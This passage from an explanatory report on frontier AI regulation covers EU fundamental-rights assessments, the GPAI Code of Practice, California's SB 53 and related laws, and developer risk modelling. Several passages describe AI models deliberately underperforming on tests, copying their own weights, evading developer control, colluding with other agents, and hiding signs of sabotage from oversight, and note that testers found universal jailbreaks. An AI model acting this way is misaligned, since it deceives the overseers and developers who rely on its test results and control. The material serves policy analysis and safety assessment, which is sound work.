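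*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a different method. It is an advisory note for researchers who apply for EU funding, not official EU guidance. The method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The rating reflects how likely and how grave the harm is, how many people are exposed and how difficult the harm is to remedy. The method does not use numerical scores or average across rights, so a good result on privacy cannot offset a bad one on equal treatment. Assessors may still disagree about what counts as "high", but the disagreement is visible.

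A score also depends on which group the vendor counts as exposed. The vendor measured the apprenticeship hazard against all 5,000 young applicants. If it had counted only the 100 who go through the tool, the initial likelihood would have been 30% and the score 5 × 4 = 20. After the vendor blocks most of the misuse, 10 teenagers still go through the tool, and it ranks 3 of them too low. The likelihood is still 30%, so the score stays at 20 even though the control prevents 27 of the 30 harms. Neither calculation is wrong, but the vendor has an incentive to choose the one that passes.

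Some harms are visible only across a population. An average employer in the example has 50 qualified women applicants, so a 5% error rate means two or three CVs ranked too low, which nobody there could distinguish from chance. The vendor can see the pattern if it pools results from all 40 employers, but its score would still not reflect the effect of many employers relying on the same tool. Suppose a woman applies to three employers with unrelated screening methods, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of qualified women at random. Her chance of being wrongly rejected by all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same tool and it makes the same mistake about her each time, the chance is 1 in 20. The expected number of wrong rejections and the score are the same in both cases, but in the second, all three employers reject the same women. The vendor could also argue that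 paragraph 3 excuses it from addressing this effect, since no design change would reduce the number of employers that buy the tool.

The vendor's other difficulty is that it doesn't run the hiring process, so it has to guess the "presumable context" of use that Article 9 requires it to consider. Its figure of 15 women is based on recruiters rereading some of the rejected CVs. If they are too busy, the figure is 20. Monitoring may not correct the guess, because employers learn how well their new recruits perform but learn nothing more about the people they rejected. A careful vendor could ask employers to interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

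### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27* of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment of their own use of a high-risk system before they first use it. The duty covers systems on the Annex III list, except those used in critical infrastructure. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. A public hospital that uses AI to screen nurses' CVs would therefore have to do the assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same tool to screen cashiers would not.

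The hospital has to describe:

- the hiring process in which it will use the tool;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The hospital can use these answers to correct assumptions in the vendor's file. A hospital with two recruiters for 3,000 CVs knows they are unlikely to reread many rejections, so it can hire help or stop using the ranking as a cut-off. But in similar cases, Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has already done. A hospital in a hurry could copy the vendor's assumptions without adding what only its own staff know about the setting.

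Article 27 has no acceptance test like the one in Article 9, so it does not forbid the hospital to go ahead if the assessment's results are bad, although discrimination law still applies. The hospital must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and its questions follow the structure of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties.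 Comments are due by 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. After adopting the final version, the AI Office will also offer the questionnaire as an online tool.

Deployers could use help with these assessments. FRA (2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that few are aware of rights beyond the familiar ones. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, argues that the duty to carry out assessments is too narrow and its procedural safeguards minimal, and calls for affected people to take an active part. A better questionnaire would not extend the duty to deployers it does not cover, such as supermarkets.

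The Omnibus may also have made it easier to carry out a superficial assessment. A deployer that has already met one of these duties in a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, may now refer to that document or paste in the relevant parts. This saves repetition, but Rijo reports that Mantelero's note finds such assessments in practice pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. A hospital's existing document may explain at length how it stores nurses' CVs but barely mention whether the tool ranks the nurses fairly.

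## Safety frameworks for the most capable models

The vendor of the CV-screening tool could list the tool's hazards because it knew how the tool would be used. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to do the same. Laws for the most capable models therefore require the developer to write a safety framework that covers all its models, then report on how it applied the framework to each one. EU officials can object that a framework is inadequate, while American states mostly check that the developer keeps the promises in it.

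The larger of the two hypothetical models in the threshold example crossed both the EU and US thresholds. Suppose its developer earns over $500 million a year and plans to release the model as an assistant that can write and run code.

### Article 55

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
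- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that can spread at scale through the products other companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

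CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU AI Act leaves unclear what providers must do in practice to assess and mitigate systemic risks (CSET, 2025). A provider can show that it complies by following a harmonised standard, once one is available, or a code of practice in the meantime. If it does neither, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying.

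### The Code of Practice, from framework to release

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's ten commitments set out Article 55's obligations as a version of ISO's five-step cycle.

The developer begins with its safety framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, when it will run quick tests during development, what would make a risk unacceptable, and who in the company is responsible. The developer must also include a forecast of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. Suppose the developer notifies the Commission of the new model on 1 February 2027 and wants to release it on 1 June. It must approve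 the framework by 1 March, because approval is due within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever methods providers accept as the best at the time, so the standard rises as the industry improves, and a developer can't meet it for long by copying a competitor's framework. At least once a year after release, the developer must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

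**Identifying risks.** The developer must assess four specified risks for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes an attack or accident with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
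- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to discrimination, concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The developer then decides which of these risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

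That last step gives a developer room to drop risks it would rather not study. For instance, the developer might conclude that discrimination is not "specific" to the most advanced capabilities, because much weaker models also produce biased answers. The four compulsory risks would not make up for that omission. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute among the Code's negotiators over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. It calls the result a compromise but finds that the four compulsory risks barely mention those rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation.

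The developer writes scenarios for each risk it identifies. In one scenario for the coding assistant, a criminal gang with little expertise might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and then shut down a dozen hospitals.

To analyse a risk, the developer first collects information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and interviews with experts. It then tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate".

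The European Commission's Code is much more demanding about the tests. Testers must try at least as hard as the relevant criminals would to get dangerous help from the model, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should have access, where appropriate, to a version with few or no safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also run tests, unless the developer searched for them early and found none.

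A developer can also skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risk scenarios. This spares developers from commissioning a full outside evaluation of every minor release. But the reference model may never have gone through the Code's process, because it can be one already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer only has to know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

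**Deciding whether to proceed.** The developer compares its findings with the acceptance criteria in its own framework, adding a safety margin for uncertainty. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable both individually and combined. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

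To add safeguards to the coding assistant, the developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for malware, monitor conversations, or limit early access to vetted customers. The Code lets the developer choose which safeguards to use but requires that they can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

The Code is more prescriptive about security. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without the developer's monitoring and strip out its other safeguards. The developer must at least be able to keep out a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also defend against insiders, and the Code counts a model that copies its own weights out of storage as an insider. The listed measures include encryption, background checks and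 a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights. A developer that omits one must achieve the same objective in another way.

These security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a model when thieves can get a better one for free. But as freely available models improve, the exemption will leave fewer models covered by the duties.

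### The model report and its updates

By the day of release, the developer gives the AI Office a model report. The core of it is a justification of why the risks are acceptable, together with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes:

- the results of the tests, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
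- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- a description of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

Officials can read the random samples to see whether a model scored low on a hacking test because it lacked the skill, or because it refused to answer or the test software crashed.

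The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately provides the justification and any major changes to the risk landscape. Officials may therefore receive the test results about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

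The public sees much less, because providers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises the Code for limiting outside scrutiny this way. Access for independent evaluators partly makes up for this. After release, providers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

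The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification. This could be a near miss involving a similar model, a new set of tools, or a decision to let the model use more computing power when it answers. If the developer makes the change, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

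### Who is responsible inside the company

In a company racing to release a model, the people who understand its risks best are often the people building it. The Code's eighth commitment deals with this conflict of interest by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. It also describes an arrangement that officials will presume to be sufficient if it suits the risks:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body, which supervises how the company manages risk.
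- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole process is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

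Suppose the head of research wants to release the coding assistant on 1 June, and the chief risk officer thinks the hacking tests need another month. The Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, but the company must give the risk officer enough staff, money, information and computing power to argue for the delay. The auditor separately tells the board whether the process is working. The company must also let staff challenge decisions about risk, and the Code suggests anonymous surveys as one way to find out whether they feel able to.

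The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment in detail. It focuses on the four roles because it finds that they need the most clarification. It analyses the legal wording, compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a checklist for allocating the roles. The study came out almost three months after the AI Office began enforcing the rules, so providers had to set up their first arrangements without it.

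### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

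A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research group METR, quotes the Commission's guidelines on what such a company should expect. The company must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

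Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, so a company does not gain one by signing and following the Code. CSET, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* all state that it does, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the coding assistant's developer followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to show that it had broken the law anyway. Following the Code gives the developer good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still find that evidence insufficient.

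### California's SB 53

California's law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, though they may make redactions for reasons such as trade secrets or security. According to the statute's text, which AGORA reproduces, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its cybersecurity and its internal governance. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

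Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in the model or system card, the technical description that many companies already publish with a new model.

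The framework must also cover risks that arise before release, when the developer's own staff use the model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The regular summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services about internal use are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

All these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines much more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of it, must present a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

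- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires an incident to meet a casualty or damage figure and also involve an item on this list, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these as alternatives. Suppose the coding assistant, acting without supervision, steals $10,000 from each of 120,000 people. The $1.2 billion loss is catastrophic if a court treats all the thefts as a single incident. With 80,000 victims, the loss would be $800 million, and the law's definition wouldn't cover it.

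The definition also leaves out attacks that a person directs. If a criminal guides the model through each step of breaking into a power company, the attack has human supervision, so it probably falls outside the second item on the list. The EU Code would cover it, because its definition of cyber offence includes making such attacks easier for malicious people. California's list also does not include manipulation.

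SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to have safety protocols in place before training began, and to commission an independent audit every year. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. But the law firm Davis Polk cautions that large developers must also carry out the practices they publish. Those that don't can face fines.

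### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have judged models themselves, prohibiting the release of any that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they align the act with California's SB 53. That law does not prohibit releasing models that pose such a risk.

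Once the act takes effect, New York will also require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk (2026). Kodama and Chen, writing two months before the final amendments, expected New York to require more detailed frameworks than California. The act could also become stricter without another vote in the legislature. It lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). In California, lawmakers removed a proposal to let the attorney general update the law's main definitions.

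Illinois's SB 315 follows the Californian pattern of published frameworks and reports, with audits on top.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives a ministry a larger role. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by presidential decree. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which specifies how to carry out these steps.

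| Law | What the developer must write | Who sees it | What the law judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | AI Office in full; the public may see summaries | Content and adherence |
| California: SB 53 | Framework, a report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risks | The public, except for redactions; internal-use summaries go to a state office | Mainly adherence, plus coverage of ten topics and a ban on misleading statements |
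| New York: RAISE Act | Framework and disclosures much like California's | The public and state regulators | Mainly adherence, but the regulator can add rules |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Framework and reports much like California's | The public | Mainly adherence, with audits |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | Completion of the required steps, as the ministry specifies them |

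### Judging the framework or enforcing its promises

SB 53 lets developers describe whatever approach they prefer in their safety frameworks, but a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Suppose one developer promises to have ten biologists spend a month testing whether each new model could help someone make a pathogen, while a competitor promises only to run an automated quiz. If the biologists stop after three weeks, the first developer has broken the law, even though it tested far more than the competitor, which has not.

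A company's lawyers will notice this and advise it to promise as little as possible. The company can also weaken a promise that becomes inconvenient. Since SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change, the first developer could cut the biologists' time from a month to a week, release the model, and explain the change to the public afterwards. The law's ban on misleading statements might apply to a company that left the old promise on its website in the meantime, but it wouldn't stop the company from lowering its standard.

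Under the EU's rules, the AI Office could tell the second developer that an automated quiz is not a state-of-the-art test for biological risk. The main argument for judging a framework's content is that a developer could follow an inadequate framework exactly and still fail to prevent a harm that kills thousands of people.

One argument for enforcing only adherence is the evidence dilemma. Nobody has a settled method for testing biological risk, so an official who insists on one may choose badly. It is also much easier to prove that a developer broke a promise than that its framework is inadequate. California would need to show little more than that the first developer missed a deadline, whereas the AI Office would need its own experts to argue with the second developer's experts about what a good test looks like. And because California's frameworks are public, researchers, customers and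 journalists can compare the two companies and put pressure on the weaker one.

The EU's approach also depends on terms that are hard to define. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring elements such as measurable risk tiers without enough guidance on how to implement them. Providers still choose their own acceptance criteria, although CSET notes that setting them in advance makes them harder to relax just before a release. The AI Office reads most of the documents in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it scrutinises them closely.

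A third option is to have outside specialists judge the content. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and governance are adequate. The government would need fewer experts of its own, but it would have to know which organisations deserve a licence.

Judging a framework's content seems the better design for the most serious risks, if the regulator has staff who can do it. The two approaches may also reinforce each other. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53, which suggests that one document could serve both. If the coding assistant's developer published such a document in California, any promise it had added to satisfy the AI Office would become enforceable there as well. The developer could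 avoid this by writing a detailed framework for the AI Office and a vaguer one for the public.

### How well the rules fit AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's databases, with little supervision. A coding assistant becomes an agent when someone lets it find a bug, write the fix and install it without a person checking each step. An agent's dangers depend on its tools and permissions as well as on the underlying model.

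The European Commission's Code applies to models, not to the systems that companies build with them, but it requires developers to consider the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Tests must reflect how people are likely to use the model, including its access to tools. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Code's list of risk sources closely matches the problems that agents raise, since it includes learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems. The Code also suggests safeguards designed for agents, such as ways to identify them and special protocols for communication between them.

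A developer may not know what its customers have built with its model. Suppose a small firm connects the model to its clients' bank accounts three months after release. The Code lists a material change in how people use a model as a possible reason to update the model report, but the developer has to find out about the change first. Each developer also reports only on its own models. If agents from three developers trade with one another and together cause a market crash, each developer may have carefully assessed its own model without assessing the combination.

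SB 53 fits agents better in one respect, because two of the three ways it lists for a model to cause a catastrophe involve acting without supervision or evading control. It fits less well when an agent's tools change but its model doesn't. The law requires a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer that gives an existing model access to customers' bank accounts might decide that the model is the same. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also counts only harm from a single incident, so 10,000 agents that each lose $200,000 in unconnected mistakes would cost their users $2 billion without reaching the threshold.

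Many of the first and most capable agents work inside the companies that develop them, where they write code and run experiments. SB 53 explicitly covers this use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that EU rules can apply to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others, or affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that maintains the developer's public chatbot would probably meet that test. It is less clear whether an agent that only helps train the next model would meet it, even though that agent may have access to the code and weights the developer most needs to protect.

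## How developers estimate risk and argue that a model is safe enough

To write its EU model report and Californian transparency report, the coding assistant's developer needs evidence of what the model can do, an estimate of the harm that could follow, and an argument that its safeguards are good enough. Among other risks, the developer must assess whether the assistant could help someone carry out an attack with a pathogen.

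### Capability tests and uplift studies

Developers usually start with a capability evaluation, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a biology task, the model might have to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and in a hacking task it might have to break into a deliberately vulnerable server. Other people can rerun the tasks, and an official can compare scores between models. But the score also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance, so a low score may only reflect a lack of effort. Testers might, for example, give the model better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts.

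A high score doesn't show that the model makes an attack more likely, because the attacker might have found the same help in a textbook. Developers call the difference a model makes its "uplift". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges this in real cases of misuse by speed, scale and depth. The drawback is that developers can use this method only after someone has misused the model.

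Before release, a developer can run a controlled trial to measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. In a hypothetical trial, 200 people with no training in biology attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of making a pathogen. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model without its safeguards. If 5 of the 100 people without the model succeed and 15 of the 100 with it do, the success rate is three times as high with the model. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8, so the true effect could be almost nothing or an eightfold increase. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show how volunteers in a teaching laboratory compare with a terrorist group that has a year to prepare.

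Companies have had to decide whether to release models when test results were inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

### Indicators that trigger safeguards

Safety frameworks typically turn test results into decisions through if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how such a rule should work. It uses two measurable proxies, a key risk indicator for the level of risk, such as the success rate in the trial, and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. If the model crosses a threshold on the risk indicator, the developer must reach a matching threshold on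 the control indicator, or pause development or release until it can.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic judged that the model had reached its "CB-1" level, at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached "CB-2", at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released Fable to the public in September 2026 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version, and restricted Mythos to vetted users.

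A rule like this specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much risk remains afterwards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who never measure the risk itself can't know how much their safeguards reduce it, or justify calling those safeguards sufficient. Testing each capability separately also doesn't show what an attacker could do by combining several.

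The companies' frameworks are generally weak on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work with Murray at the research group SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each point would still score only 39%. They graded what companies had written, so a company may do more or less in practice.

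### From capability to expected harm

A risk model traces the path from a capability to the harm it could cause. It estimates how many people would try an attack, how often they would try, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The calculation below, which uses only invented numbers, combines the first three estimates into a rate of successful attacks.

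Without the coding assistant, there are 0.01 successful biological attacks a year, or one a century, and each kills 1,000 people. The assistant would triple the rate without safeguards, but its safeguards stop 90% of the increase.

- Expected deaths without the assistant: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 a year
- Expected deaths with the assistant and no safeguards: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 a year, or 20 extra
- Extra deaths with safeguards: 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 a year

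The developer could report that its safeguards cut the extra expected deaths from 20 a year to 2. But nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of ten. Changing any one of them by that much, and keeping the others fixed, moves the answer tenfold:

| Input | Value used: 2 extra deaths a year | Tenfold lower: 0.2 extra deaths | Tenfold higher: 20 extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year without the model | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
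| Deaths per attack | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Increase in attacks due to the model | 200% | 20% | 2,000% |
| Share of the increase that safeguards miss | 10% | 1% | 100% |

If all four inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 0.0002 or as high as 20,000. That is very unlikely, since some errors normally cancel out. Analysts account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its plausible range and calculates the result thousands of times.

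Suppose the safeguards stop exactly 90% of the increase, and each of the other three inputs independently has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the value used. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, 90% of the results fall between about 0.04 and 108 extra deaths a year. The median is still 2, but the average, which is the expected number of deaths, is about 38 because a few very high results pull it up. Two developers could therefore use the same assumptions and one could report 2 deaths and the other 38, depending on whether they chose the median or the average.

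Experience would correct the estimate very slowly. If there is one attack a century on average, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If there are three, it is still 74%.

### A published model of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are far more common than biological attacks, so there is more data to start from. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack, which they chose and refined with four security experts. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage from each successful attack. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. They used records of past attacks and expert review to set a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI, and expressed the result as an expected economic loss per year.

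Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each factor, using scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, as indicators. For one of the nine scenarios, nine experts estimated how a model that could do a given task would affect attackers, and gave a confidence interval for each estimate. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. To produce estimates for more scenarios, the researchers had language models play the experts and had one human expert look for implausible answers. They combined the estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation.

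The AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in both tests. In these estimates, AI increased the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage they caused, and no one factor accounted for most of the added risk.

The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and they varied more as the hacking tasks got harder. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more confident, and the gap between the two groups' estimates widened as the tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable systems, the ones regulators worry about most. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions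 at this stage.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. It starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this coding assistant does not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack". It then explains why a set of narrower claims, each of which needs its own evidence, would make the main claim true. This structure lets a reviewer see which conclusions would no longer hold if a particular test turned out to be faulty. The justification in an EU model report serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

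Stelling and colleagues list three types of argument that developers typically use:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. The evidence comes from capability tests and uplift trials.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the capability. The evidence comes from attempts to defeat filters, monitoring and security.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful action. The evidence comes from watching how it behaves and examining its internal workings.

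The simplest argument for a model's safety is an inability argument, which claims that the model isn't capable of causing the harm in question. It is also the first to fail as models improve. Anthropic can no longer make this argument about help with known chemical and biological weapons, though it still makes it about new ones. When a developer can no longer argue inability, it has to rely on its safeguards.

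The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that model safeguards have improved. The time that staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. However, they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of work may deter a casual user, but it is a minor obstacle for a group planning a biological attack.

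A control argument also depends on the company switching its safeguards on. Anthropic deployed filters against bioweapons requests in May 2025, but they did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). During that period, a safety case that cited only the filters' test results could have overstated the company's protection, even if those results were accurate.

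Alignment arguments matter most for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, such as sabotaging its developer's safety research. They get harder to support as models improve, because more capable models are better at working out what their testers want to see.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed public attempts to make such an argument. Its 186 pages cover catastrophic risks from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, as they stood on 15 July 2026. Misalignment here means a model doing something, other than by honest mistake, that an informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable.

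The misalignment chapter has the most formal structure, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains step by step. Anthropic names eight pathways to catastrophe. They include a model deliberately doing poor safety research, copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in a major government. It then sorts misalignment into three types: known problems, unknown problems that appear across many situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones. For each type, it uses the formula:

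expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic uses words rather than numbers in the formula. For instance, it considers unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and judges that if such misalignment did exist, staff would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

Much of the case depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. In several other claims, Anthropic infers that a danger is unlikely because staff haven't seen signs of it, and that inference works only if the models can't hide the signs.

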